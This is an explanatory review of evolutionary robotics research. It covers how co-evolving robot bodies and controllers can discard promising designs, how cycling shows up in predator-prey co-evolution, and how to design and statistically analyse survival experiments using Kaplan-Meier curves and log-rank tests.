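*Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) explains fragile co-adaptation using the example of a four-legged robot. The robot's controller contracts a muscle near the hip with just enough force to swing a leg forward and complete a step. A mutation then lengthens the legs but doesn't change the controller.

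A robot with longer legs could take longer strides, but the legs are harder to swing. A uniform leg that is 20% longer and equally thick has 73% more rotational inertia about the hip, so the old muscle force no longer brings it forward in time. The robot stumbles and scores below its parent, and the program discards it after one test. A retuned controller might have made it faster than its parent, but finding one takes many controller mutations.

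Cheney and colleagues tried giving such robots more time. Their soft robots were made of up to 125 small cubes, or voxels, some of which were muscles that swelled and shrank. Evolution shaped the body and set the rhythm and timing of the muscles, and each robot's score was the distance it travelled. Each mutation changed either the body or the controller.

In the protected version, each robot's age was the number of generations since its body last changed. Controller mutations did not reset it. A robot could lose its place only to a better one of the same age or younger. Suppose a parent of age 300 travels 20 voxels and its newly mutated child travels 12. The parent cannot eliminate the child, because the parent's controller has had 300 generations to adapt to its body. Both lines keep receiving controller mutations, and if the child's line reaches 21 voxels, it can eliminate the parent's.

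Cheney and colleagues ran 30 trials with protection and 30 without, each for 5,000 generations. The best robots travelled 32.0 voxels on average with protection and 21.7 without it. Without protection, progress had nearly stopped by generation 1,000. Over the remaining 4,000 generations, the average rose only from 21.0 to 21.7, while with protection it rose from 25.9 to 32.0. New bodies that started out worse than their parents later overtook them about 77 times per trial with protection, compared with 1.4 times without it.

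Protection also keeps the population more varied, which might help by itself. To test this, Cheney and colleagues ran a control in which a controller mutation reset the age and a body mutation did not. These robots travelled 22.0 voxels, not significantly farther than robots with no protection. The benefit evidently came from giving controllers time to adapt to new bodies. In preliminary trials, varying the ratio of body to controller mutations from 1:99 to 99:1 did not solve the problem either.

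### Better bodies that the search missed

If specialised controllers block new bodies, a controller that cannot specialise should remove the obstacle. Mertan and Cheney (2024) tested this in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, using two-dimensional soft robots of up to 25 or 49 blocks that had to cross level ground or a flexible bridge. In some runs, the body evolved together with a small neural network that controlled each muscle block. In others, only the body evolved, and every muscle block alternated between full expansion and full contraction.

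The fixed controller led to better robots in all four combinations of body size and terrain, with ten runs of each. To check whether this was only because steady pulsing is a good way to move, Mertan and Cheney took the bodies from the fixed-controller runs and evolved neural networks for them while keeping the bodies unchanged. These robots beat the ones whose bodies and networks had evolved together in every setting except the larger robots on the bridge.

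New networks for the jointly evolved bodies did no better than the old ones, so extra training does not explain the difference. The joint search had missed bodies that could have moved further or faster with the same type of controller. But part of the original gap did come from the networks, because in three settings they never matched simple pulsing on the bodies that had evolved with pulsing.

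Mertan and Cheney compare the problem to a first-mover advantage in business. A body that appears early accumulates thousands of generations of controller improvements, and a later body has to compete with it immediately, using a controller made for a different body.

### A map of 1.3 million bodies

To show exactly which good bodies a search rejects, researchers need to know how well every body could perform. In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney estimated this for all 1,305,840 usable bodies on a three-by-three grid. Each cell can be empty or hold one of four materials, and a usable body needs at least three muscle blocks.

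For each body, they evolved a population of 20 controllers for 300 generations and recorded the best score. This took roughly 8 billion controller tests across all bodies. A robot that never moved scored −5, and one that reached the end of the course just before time ran out scored about 1.

The map is less reliable for the best bodies. After 300 generations the overall ranking of bodies had settled, but the ranking of the best 1% was still changing. Early in training, the ranking of the best bodies had no correlation with their final ranking, so selection between good bodies at that stage was close to random. Later searches found better controllers for 94,201 bodies, and Mertan and Cheney updated the map with the new scores.

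They then ran three methods that evolve body and controller together, with 100 runs of 10,000 generations each. Age-fitness Pareto optimisation adds random newcomers and shields young lineages from older ones. MAP-Elites keeps an archive of the best robot for each combination of muscle and passive blocks. The third method, from Cheney and colleagues, protects new bodies.

| Method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that stopped one mutation from a better body |
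|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | 17 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Protection of new bodies | 13 of 100 | 57 of 100 |

Near-optimal here means a score in the top 30% of the range, which only 308 bodies reached. In the runs counted on the right, changing one block of the final body would have raised its score on the map.

When Mertan and Cheney gave a program the map's scores, so that it only had to evolve bodies, it consistently found near-optimal ones, even with a smaller population and a tenth as many generations. Without the map, a body mutation lowered a robot's immediate score by much more than it lowered the body's potential, and all three methods regularly discarded the more promising body.

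Protection did slightly worse than the other two methods on average, but it produced the best robot of all 300 runs. Mertan and Cheney suggest that their version may have differed too much from the original, which protected a robot only if its body had changed by a minimum amount. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cheney and colleagues' main experiment had no such minimum either. The choice of comparison may matter more, since Cheney and colleagues compared protection with plain selection for distance, while Mertan and Cheney compared it with two methods that already preserve variety.

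The map also gave evidence for evolving body and controller together. For two bodies, training from scratch was very unlikely to match the best known controllers, whose ancestors had driven a series of different bodies before the final one. Mertan and Cheney suggest that this worked as goal-switching, in which a controller that has stopped improving on one body can improve on another and then return to the first with that improvement.

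The comparison favoured joint evolution, as the researchers acknowledge. The best controllers came from 300 long runs, whereas each body got only ten new attempts with half the population size. The best result from many runs will often look hard to repeat. A stronger test would choose bodies without regard to record scores and give both approaches the same amount of computation.

### When agents learn by reinforcement and must survive

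Most of these experiments score bodies by distance travelled and improve controllers by random mutation. With reinforcement learning, the risk that bodies stop improving too early depends on what newborns inherit. If every newborn starts with an untrained controller, it has no habits to unlearn that suited its parent's legs, so a longer leg is no special disadvantage at birth.

The program can still undervalue a body that learns slowly. Song and colleagues tested this with PPO in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*. On a task where soft robots carried a box, scores after 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds of training significantly underestimated what the bodies could eventually do. The gap was no longer significant after 2,000 rounds. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) also reports fast and slow learners among rigid robots, so the problem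 is not limited to soft ones.

If newborns inherit well-adapted weights, the longer-leg problem returns. Reinforcement learning can retune a controller within one life, whereas mutation would need many generations, but in a shared world the agent may starve before it has relearned. Fragile co-adaptation could therefore do more harm in a shared world than in the distance experiments, where a protected robot can perform badly for many generations.

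Scoring by survival time also changes the speed of takeover, because lifespans are so noisy that a type living 5% longer on average wins only 51.2% of its contests with the other type. For a contest that the better type wins with probability $p$, Goldberg and Deb's analysis gives a takeover time of about

$$t \approx \frac{2}{2p-1}\,\ln(N-1)$$

With 100 agents, this comes to about 380 generations instead of 9. A neutral type that spreads through the whole population by chance takes only about 200. A small population selected on single lifespans is therefore more likely to lose its variety through drift than through the best body spreading quickly.

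An experiment in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (Qiu, Yang and Cygan, 2026) gives some evidence of how early death might affect which body looks best. Qiu, Yang and Cygan took 100 robot bodies evolved with Gupta and colleagues' method and trained 900 PPO controllers to walk on flat ground. The strict rule ended a training attempt when the robot's torso dropped below half its starting height. The lenient rule ended it below a fifth of that height, and the last rule never ended an attempt because of a fall. The reward was forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, with no bonus for staying upright, so the rules changed only which situations the robots practised in. All the controllers took the same test afterwards.

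The ranking of bodies under the strict rule correlated at only 0.21 with their ranking when falls never ended an attempt. Random differences between training runs alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.89. Bodies that had evolved on flat ground got 45% less reward when trained without a fall limit than under the lenient rule, while bodies that had evolved on rough ground got only 16% less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that rough ground had already selected for bodies that cope well with awkward positions.

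An agent that dies in a shared world also stops practising, so it learns little about recovering from its worst mistakes. We might therefore expect survival to favour different bodies from those that win when every agent can finish its training. The experiment does not test this directly, however, because the final score was speed rather than time survived, and a robot that fell got another attempt.

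A world with many dangers can also narrow the range of bodies. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, evolved the leg sizes and controllers of a two-legged walker. One set of populations lived on flat ground. Another moved every five generations to the next of five courses, which included pits, stumps and stairs. The populations that changed courses ended up with less varied bodies than those on flat ground. Stensby and colleagues think a walker that failed on any one course was likely to lose its place, which left only cautious all-rounders. Those walkers were also more robust, doing best on the hardest unfamiliar courses. Selecting for survival can reduce variety in a similar way, since an agent that escapes predators but cannot find food still dies.

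### Comparing the remedies

The right remedy depends on the cause. To find it, an experimenter can save some of the bodies that selection discards and train them thoroughly. If many of them become better than the survivors, the program is scoring new bodies too low. If they stay worse and the population consists of close relatives, takeover or drift is the more likely cause.

**Longer training before selection** is the most direct remedy for undervalued bodies. In Song and colleagues' experiments, good bodies generally became more varied as training got longer. *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots* (2020) reports that giving controllers enough computing time filled significantly more of an archive of designs.

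Too much training can also reduce variety. Song and colleagues' program normally lets the likely survivors learn up to 10% faster than average before it extends training. When they tightened this limit to 7% or 4%, the program used more training, but the good bodies became less varied on two of three tasks. They suggest that nearly complete training makes the ranking so exact that lower-ranked bodies no longer survive by chance. If so, more accurate scores prevent undervaluing but speed up takeover. A designer who lengthens training could compensate with weaker selection, for example by holding tournaments of two instead of four.

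**Protection by age** is useful when children inherit a controller and the program decides which robots to remove. It takes little extra code, but the program needs a rule for what counts as a meaningful change of body. For robots of up to 1,000 cubes, Cheney and colleagues reset the age only when a mutation changed more than 20% of the cubes. In a harder version with neural-network controllers that used sensors, robots travelled 31.3 voxels under this rule, compared with 17.2 under the basic rule and 13.9 without protection.

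This rule adds little when every body is trained from scratch for the same length of time, because the controllers being compared are already equally trained. If children inherit trained weights, the age could count learning updates since the last change of body. In a shared world, the nearest equivalent is parental care. Cheney and colleagues point out that human infants don't need to move fast because their parents carry them. A designer could have parents give each child more energy, so that it has time to adapt before it must feed itself. The extra energy would also keep children with bad bodies alive, so it should last only as long as learning usually takes.

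**Diversity archives** prevent one type of body from filling the population. On Mertan and Cheney's map, MAP-Elites was the method least likely to stop next to a better body, yet its final robots were no better overall than those from age-fitness Pareto optimisation. MAP-Elites also undervalued new bodies the most, probably because a new body has to beat the robot already in its place in the archive, which may have a highly tuned controller. An archive therefore works best when each new body gets enough training.

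Different environments can preserve variety in a similar way. Stensby and colleagues also tested POET, a method that creates new courses during the run and keeps a separate population on each. It regularly tests every population on every course and copies the best one for each course to that course. Even within a single population, bodies stayed more varied than on flat ground or on the five changing courses. POET used the same number of walking tests as the other set-ups, but its courses had not become very difficult by the end of the runs.

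Controllers that transfer between bodies reduce the initial penalty for a new design. De Bruin and colleagues, for example, used identical networks in all the blocks. Mertan and Cheney's 2024 comparison also used such networks, but the joint search still missed better bodies.

Another approach is to train one controller on many bodies. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) found that when they trained a shared controller while the bodies evolved, the population collapsed to similar designs that were easy for the controller to steer. When they trained the controller first and then kept adjusting it to the current population, the bodies became both better and more varied. Their method calculates improvements directly from the simulator's physics instead of using reinforcement learning, so it needs a simulator built for that purpose.

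A designer can also create a shared controller from many separate ones. In *Towards Multi-Morphology Controllers with Diversity and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Mertan and Cheney first evolved varied bodies with their own controllers, then trained one network to imitate all the controllers. The network could control bodies that were not in its training data, and it was a better starting point for further training than a random network. In a survival world, starting with such a network could keep a newborn with an unusual body alive through the period when it would otherwise starve.

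## Judging progress when opponents evolve too

Prey that live longer than their ancestors may not be better at escaping, because their predators may have changed too. To find out whether the prey have improved, an experimenter has to let agents from different generations meet. This isn't necessary when the task stays the same, as when robots are judged by how far they walk over flat ground.

Suppose an experimenter saves some predators and prey early in a run and again late in the run, then times how long each group of prey survives against each group of predators. The table shows three possible sets of results, in average steps before capture.

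| Prey | Predators | Both sides improve | Both sides get worse | Both sides switch tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | early | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| early | late | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| late | early | 400 | 150 | 120 |
| late | late | 200 | 300 | 200 |

During the run, the experimenter sees only the first and last rows. When both sides improve, the prey's lifespan stays at 200 steps, although late prey survive twice as long as early prey against either group of predators. When both sides get worse, lifespan rises by half because the predators have declined more than the prey. When both sides switch tactics, lifespan does not change and neither generation is better overall.

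Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who keeps running but stays in place. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress that a plot of lifespan does not separate. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress against all possible opponents. The prey that switched tactics made local progress, since they last 200 steps against late predators, while early prey last 100. But they made no historical progress, because early predators catch them sooner.

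### Cycling through old strategies

Predators and prey can cycle through the same tactics forever, even though each switch improves their results against their current opponents. In the last column of the table, early predators catch early prey in 200 steps. Predators that adopt the late tactic cut this to 100. The prey respond with their own late tactic and get back to 200. The predators then return to their early tactic, which catches late prey in 120 steps. The prey return to their early tactic too, which raises their survival time to 200 steps and puts both sides back where they started.

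*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) describes this four-step cycle and reports cycling in simulations of small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, while the prey was twice as fast but could sense only objects a few centimetres away. Populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolved for 100 generations. A predator scored a point if it touched the prey within 500 steps; otherwise the prey scored the point.

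Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robots of each generation against the best opponents of every generation. On average, later robots did no better than earlier ones. In all ten runs, the predators kept losing and rediscovering the same two kinds of hunting strategy. This cycling occurred even though each robot had faced champions from the previous ten generations during evolution. A richer environment made cycling less likely.

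Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada's *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots* also showed cycling, in experiments that used both physical and simulated robots and scored them only by the time until contact. Two decades later, Simione and Nolfi (2019) found no evidence of long-term global progress in the experiments published by then, and reported that cycling was the most common outcome. Co-evolution can also lose an ideal solution after finding it. Benford and Lehre therefore developed a way to prove when an algorithm will keep a Nash equilibrium once it finds one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

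Agents can gain useful skills by evolving against opponents, even if they make no lasting progress against them. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), digital prey that evolved alongside predators tried a wider range of behaviour without any steady escalation. They also became better at foraging, apparently because they reused parts of the behaviour that helped them sense and flee predators to sense and fetch food. Foraging is a convenient test because food doesn't evolve, so scores from different generations are comparable.

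### When one side becomes too strong

Selection needs some agents to score higher than others. Nolfi and Floreano point out that if a prey is so good that no predator in the population can catch it, every predator scores zero and selection cannot favor any of them. The problem begins earlier, when predators can still catch the prey but rarely do. Suppose ordinary predators catch a champion prey in 0.1% of contests and a mutant catches it in 0.3%. In ten contests, the mutant still has a 97% chance of scoring zero, like most of the others. The predators then change mainly by drift, and the prey no longer face a challenge that would improve them.

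A designer can handicap the stronger side. Nolfi and Pagliuca gave their predators a top wheel speed 15% below that of the prey, to keep either side from reaching the highest or lowest possible score. Scoring survival time instead of escapes helps when the predators catch every prey, since a prey that lasts 300 steps scores higher than one that lasts 200, but it doesn't help the predators when every prey escapes. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who simulated pursuit and evasion in the 1990s, also scored the distance between the two agents, which gives a predator some credit for a near miss. Floreano and colleagues note that this choice significantly affects which behaviour evolves.

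The losing side's fate depends on how the program replaces agents. If the program refills each population to 100, ineffective predators can persist indefinitely, whereas in a shared world they starve. Predators can also die out because they hunt too well. In one of Kanagawa and Doya's runs, they starved after eating most of the prey.

A population can survive but lose a skill. If only one predator can catch an unusual prey, selection may still remove that predator because it does badly against common prey. Rosin and Belew (1997) addressed this kind of loss with competitive fitness sharing, which they tested on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the agents that beat it. If fifty agents beat the same opponent, each gets 0.02 points, while an agent that is the only one to beat an opponent gets the full point.

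Both sides can also stop innovating and settle into a stable state. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites 1998 work by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack on the difficulty of avoiding both this outcome and the collapse of one side. The stable state is indistinguishable by lifespan alone from an arms race in which both sides improve at the same rate.

### Cycles in numbers

Predator and prey numbers can rise and fall without any evolution. The standard description, the Lotka–Volterra model, follows the number of prey $N$ and the number of predators $P$:

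$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN - bNP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = cNP - dP$$

Prey multiply at rate $a$, and each predator kills a fraction $b$ of them per unit of time. Eating prey lets predators reproduce at a rate set by $c$, and predators die at rate $d$. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and reduce the prey until the predators starve and the prey recover. The predators peak about a quarter of a cycle after the prey.

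The four constants never change, so the agents' abilities stay the same, but their lifespans still vary. Each prey's risk of capture is $bP$ per step, so with $b = 0.0001$ it lives 167 steps on average among 60 predators and 83 among 120. An experimenter who sampled the prey at these two moments might conclude that they had become much worse at escaping.

The reverse happened in Nolfi and Floreano's experiment, where strategies cycled while the populations stayed at 100. In a shared world, both kinds of cycle can happen at once. To separate them, an experimenter can save agents from different phases of a population cycle and test them all with the same numbers of predators and prey. If the agents perform equally well, the change in lifespan came from changing population sizes.

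Learning also affects population cycles. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports in a single sentence that predator learning tends to stabilise numbers while prey learning makes them oscillate. This finding is based on four studies from 2015 to 2021, so it may not hold in every world. In Yamada and colleagues' world, after both predators and prey had learned, one set of trained networks produced regular cycles, while with another the numbers became nearly constant.

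What the agents learn may matter as much as which side learns. The same review describes a 2025 model with three species that hunt each other in a ring, as in rock-paper-scissors. In earlier versions, species died out when individuals moved too much. When each species learned where to move, extinction became rare even with a lot of movement. The agents had learned to flee their predators and stay near their prey. If one tendency became much stronger than the other, coexistence became less stable.

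### Prey against predators that never change

In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (September 2026), Van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina simulated 100 prey and one faster predator that did not evolve. The predator followed one of four fixed rules, heading for the centre of the flock, the nearest prey, a random prey or the prey furthest from the centre.

Six inherited numbers between 0 and 1 controlled how the prey moved. Three controlled flocking by setting how strongly each prey matched its neighbours' direction, moved towards them and kept its distance from them. The other three controlled the escape moves, which were turning aside ("dodge"), moving directly away ("repel") and weaving ("wiggle"). All 100 prey in a simulation shared the same six numbers, and the fitness score was how many were alive after 2,000 steps. This selects for group survival, so a prey cannot gain by putting its neighbours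 in danger.

Each run evolved 30 sets of numbers for 30 generations, with five runs for each hunting rule. Because the predator never changed, a higher score meant the prey had become better at surviving that predator. Against a predator that chased the nearest prey, average survival rose from below 50% to about 60% within ten generations. Against a predator that headed for the centre of the flock, nearly all the prey survived from the start, because the centre is usually empty space.

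The runs still differed in some traits. With the predator that chased the nearest prey, all five runs ended with a repel value of 0.2 or less, but differed in wiggle and in how strongly prey moved towards their neighbours. With the predator that chased the outermost prey, the only traits the runs shared were low repel and fairly high wiggle. The abstract reports low repel values for all four hunting rules, but the detailed results give values between 0.4 and 1 for the predator that headed for the centre.

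Van Haren and colleagues suggest that there are several local optima and some traits may have mattered less than others. Drift could also explain some of the differences between runs. In a population of 30, the random choice of parents alone would remove about two thirds of the original variation in 30 generations. Selection was weak when nearly all prey survived, because a set of numbers that saved 98 prey instead of 96 was only 2% more likely to become a parent. Differences between runs are poor evidence of an arms race because they appear even when the opponent never changes.

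The prey also found a strategy that worked because every simulation started them in the same evenly spaced grid. In three of the five runs with the predator that chased the nearest prey, the best prey flew straight ahead and ignored the predator. Their even spacing kept it from eating several at once, so many were still alive when time ran out. Varying the starting positions would show whether the prey had learned anything more general.

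### Testing against ancestors and outsiders

Cliff and Miller introduced the best-known test for historical progress in 1995. The experimenter saves the best individual of each generation and, after the run, plays it against the best opponent from each earlier generation. They called the resulting plot CIAO, for "current individual against ancestral opponents". In some of their runs, agents could catch or escape opponents from hundreds of generations earlier, but other runs produced no good pursuers or evaders.

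Nolfi and Floreano extended the test to later opponents and called it a Master Tournament. A run of 100 generations requires 10,000 contests, one for each pairing of a predator generation with a prey generation. In an ideal arms race, predators would catch all earlier prey and lose to all later ones. In Nolfi and Floreano's best run, the predators' wins were spread about evenly between earlier and later prey.

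These tests can miss a cycle if the experimenter saves too few generations. If strategies repeat every 50 generations and the program saves agents at the same interval, all the saved agents will look alike. Averaging several runs can also hide cycles, because one run may be improving while another is getting worse. Looking at each run separately before averaging is safer.

Ancestral opponents also come from a single run, so prey that can escape all of them may be helpless against predators from another run. A fixed panel of opponents from independent runs tests for this, provided the agents never train against it. A panel also lets an experimenter compare two training methods by testing agents from both against the same opponents.

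A panel can reveal only the weaknesses its members exploit. One of Nolfi and Pagliuca's champion predators was generally effective, but when one prey moved back and forth, the predator spun harmlessly on the spot. Without that prey, the panel would have missed the fault. A panel can also become too easy, because prey that escape every member cannot score higher. The experimenter can then add stronger opponents and report the old and new results separately, so the old scores remain comparable.

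When agents learn during their lives, the experimenter also has to decide what to save and whether learning continues during the test. Testing trained policies with learning switched off measures how skilled the agents were when the program saved them. If learning stays on, an ancestor can adapt to its modern opponents, so the result also depends on how fast it learns. The choice may affect predators and prey differently. Floreano and colleagues found that predators benefited from changes in a consistent direction during their lives, while prey tried to exploit unpredictable behaviour.

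### Keeping past champions in training

Ancestors can also serve as training opponents, as in Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame", a collection of saved champions. An agent that has to beat old opponents as well as current ones cannot easily gain by forgetting an old skill.

This reduced cycling in Nolfi and Floreano's robots but did not always make them better. In one experiment, ordinary co-evolution tended to outperform the version with a hall of fame. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that a simple strategy that suits current opponents and is easy to change can be more useful than a complex one that works against everybody. The archive also fills up with old opponents. After 1,000 generations, a random draw of ten champions has only a 40% chance of including one from the latest 50 generations.

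Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four ways of choosing training opponents, with ten runs of each. Each contest between simulated predators and prey lasted up to 1,000 steps, and each run used 75 billion steps. In the final test, the 40 champion predators faced the 40 champion prey. The table converts the average scores into steps, counting an escape as 1,000.

| Method | Training opponents | Steps predators needed | Steps prey lasted |
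|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | random past champions | 718 | 511 |
| Maxsolve\* | past champions, without those that others consistently outperform | 665 | 552 |
| Archive\* | past champions from ten populations | 585 | 613 |
| Generalist | strong opponents from a current population of 80 | 428 | 720 |

The Generalist method uses no archive. Every 20 generations, it copies ten randomly chosen agents and picks the ten current opponents that do best against them. The copies evolve against these ten opponents for 20 generations and then face all 80 current opponents. A copy replaces one of the worst agents only if it outperforms that agent against all 80, so improvements that work only against the ten training opponents tend to disappear.

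All four methods led to global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist agents improved steadily, while the others sometimes got worse. The Generalist champions were significantly better than those from each of the other methods. Nolfi and Pagliuca also rank Archive\* above Maxsolve\*, but the difference was not statistically significant when the two were compared directly. The robots' network weights evolved but stayed fixed during their lives, so the ranking might change for agents that learn.

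*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes cycling and related failures to the lack of a reference opponent that is stable but keeps improving, and proposes a method that supplies one. It aims to avoid both a fixed opponent that becomes too easy and an evolving one that makes scores impossible to compare. Random opponents don't solve this problem because, although they are always new, they never improve. Nolfi and Pagliuca cite earlier work in which agents trained against random opponents performed considerably worse than those trained with a version of Maxsolve.

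Past champions are harder to use for training in a shared world. Releasing ancestral predators among living prey would change the number of predators and the food left for the others, and the ancestors could breed with the current population. To study natural selection in such a world, an experimenter should keep the saved agents out of the main run and test them in separate copies of the world.

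## Designing and reading a survival experiment

A survival experiment is easier to interpret if the experimenter decides in advance what to time, when to stop, which groups to compare and how many trials to run. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's 2026 reconstruction of Ackley and Littman's 1991 world is a good example because it includes the statistics that the original lacked. They ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each of eight kinds of population.

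Besides the neural populations and the random walkers, the study included three kinds of population that used short lists of if–then rules instead of networks, both to choose moves and to evaluate situations. A rule's condition can be partly true, so reinforcement learning can adjust it gradually, much as it adjusts a network's weights.

### What to time

To find out whether a trait helps its carriers, the experimenter should compare the lifespans and offspring of agents with and without it in the same world. The experimenter should measure how long the whole population survives to find out whether learning protects it from extinction.

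Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo formally describe each agent's goal as living as long as possible, but in their results they compare how long populations last. A population average of 1,075 steps therefore doesn't show how long individual agents lived. The agents learn from their inherited evaluation of the situation, as in the 1991 system, rather than from survival time.

The choice also determines what counts as one observation. A single world can supply thousands of lifespans, which are not independent, but it has only one extinction time. Measuring extinction time also requires a program that lets populations die out and does not guarantee a minimum number of births.

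### When to stop

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stopped at 2,000 steps because of hardware limits. By then, 23% of populations of the longest-lasting kind were still alive, compared with 2% of the shortest-lasting kind. Most populations had died out, so 2,000 steps was long enough to show a difference between the kinds.

The comparison can still depend on the step limit. Half the neural populations that learned and evolved had died out by step 888, and half the rule-based populations that only evolved had died out by step 891. Stopping at about step 900 would have shown nearly equal shares of both still alive. At step 2,000, 12% of the neural populations and 6% of the rule-based ones were still alive.

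Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, warn that researchers may be tempted to choose whichever time limit gives the most significant result. It is safer to set the limit using a few pilot runs and exclude those runs from the final analysis. If the experiment is about evolution, the pilot runs should also record how many generations pass before the limit, because a number of steps is hard to interpret without knowing how long agents take to breed.

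### Which groups to compare

Testing learning and evolution together requires four groups: both, learning only, evolution only, and neither. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran all four with neural networks but only three with rules. The table gives the average number of steps until extinction, counting populations that survived as 2,000 steps.

| | Without evolution | With evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, no learning | 905 | 837 |
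| Neural networks, learning | 1,015 | 1,075 |
| Rules, no learning | not tested | 1,013 |
| Rules, learning | 1,149 | 1,277 |

With neural networks, evolution shortened survival by 69 steps when agents could not learn and lengthened it by 61 when they could. Averaging the two effects would give a loss of 4 steps and suggest that evolution hardly matters. Running only one of the comparisons would also hide how much the effect of evolution depends on learning.

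The results for rules are harder to interpret because the experiment had no group with fixed random rules. Rule-based populations that only evolved lasted 1,013 steps, compared with 837 for neural ones, but random rules might last that long without evolving.

Random walkers are a useful baseline, but they cannot replace the group with neither learning nor evolution, because a network with fixed random weights still responds to what the agent sees. Populations with such networks lasted 42 steps longer than random walkers.

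The experimenter must also specify what "without evolution" means. Newborns could copy a parent's weights exactly or receive new random ones. If they copy their parents, family lines that survive better can still spread, so selection continues even without mutation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe the fixed group only as having fixed weights and no evolution, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the open code.

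### How many runs

The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that would matter. The sample-size formula for lifespans also works for whole populations, with the sum of the two groups' variances, $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$, in place of $2\sigma^2$. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world, the standard deviations are about 490 steps with learning and evolution and 450 with learning alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups, an experimenter would need about 90 runs per group if the difference were 200 steps and about 940 if it were 61 steps. With 20 runs per group, the experimenter would be likely to detect only very large differences in such a world.

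Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo gave each numbered trial the same random seed in every group, so trial 17, for example, started from the same layout in all of them. An analyst can therefore subtract one group's result from another's trial by trial, which removes some of the luck of starting in an easy or hard world. The paper's tests treat the groups as independent, so they may overstate the uncertainty. The seeds depend on the computer's clock at the start of a batch, so anyone who copies this method should save the clock value so that others can repeat the runs.

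### Runs that end before extinction

Statisticians call a survival time censored when observation stops before the event, as it did for every population still alive at step 2,000.

Leaving out these trials would discard the most successful populations. For neural populations that learned, the averages would fall to about 950 steps with evolution and 921 without it, and the gain from adding evolution would shrink from 61 steps to 29.

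The Kaplan–Meier curve uses the information from unfinished runs. It estimates the share of populations that survive past each time $t$:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of extinctions at time $t_j$, and $n_j$ is the number of runs still in progress just before it.

Suppose six worlds are run. Populations die out at steps 400, 700 and 1,200, a computer crash ends one run at step 900, and two populations are still alive at the limit of 2,000 steps. The curve starts at 1. At step 400, one of six populations dies out, so the curve falls to 5/6, or 0.83. At step 700, one of the remaining five dies out, and the curve falls to 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67. The crash does not lower the curve, but it leaves only three runs in progress. When one of these three populations dies out at step 1,200, the curve falls to 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 and stays there until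 the limit.

The calculation in effect assumes that the crashed world would have done as well on average as the three that were still running at step 900. According to Bland and Altman's *The logrank test*, the method requires censoring to be unrelated to prognosis. A simulation can easily break this rule. Large populations use more memory and take longer to simulate, so a limit on memory or computing hours cuts off thriving worlds more often than struggling ones. Limiting runs by simulated steps avoids part of this problem, and saving each world regularly lets the experimenter resume it after a crash.

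These concerns did not apply to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's data, because every unfinished trial had reached step 2,000. Their Kaplan–Meier curves therefore show the share of trials still running at each step.

Censoring is more complicated for individual lifespans because agents are born throughout a run. An agent born at step 1,900 and still alive at step 2,000 has a recorded life of only 100 steps, while one born at the start may have died at step 400. *Survival probabilities (the Kaplan-Meier method)* (Bland and Altman, 1998) describes the same problem with patients who join a medical study at different times. The experimenter should measure time from each agent's birth and treat agents still alive at the end as censored.

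The right-hand end of a survival curve is often based on very few cases. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests ending the plot where fewer than five patients in any group remain under observation. Even the shortest-lasting group in the 2026 experiment had 92 populations left at the limit, but a similar group with only 20 runs would probably have one or none.

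### The log-rank test

The log-rank test checks whether two groups die out at different rates. Each time an extinction occurs, it calculates how many to expect in each group if the risk were the same in both.

Call the six worlds above group A, and suppose that populations in a group B die out at steps 300, 500, 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,500. Just before step 300, six worlds are running in each group, so group A's expected share of that extinction is 6/12, or 0.50. Just before step 400, group A still has six worlds and group B has five, so group A's share is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding up the shares for all nine extinctions gives 5.31 expected in group A and 3.69 in group B. The actual numbers are 3 and 6. Bland and Altman's version of the test then gives

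$$\chi^2=\frac{(3-5.31)^2}{5.31}+\frac{(6-3.69)^2}{3.69}\approx 2.5$$

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level, so these 12 runs do not establish a difference.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo used a slightly different version of the test to compare neural and rule-based populations that both learned and evolved. The neural populations had 3,521 extinctions, where about 2,801 would be expected if the groups did not differ, giving a test statistic of 323. This leaves almost no doubt that the groups differ, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

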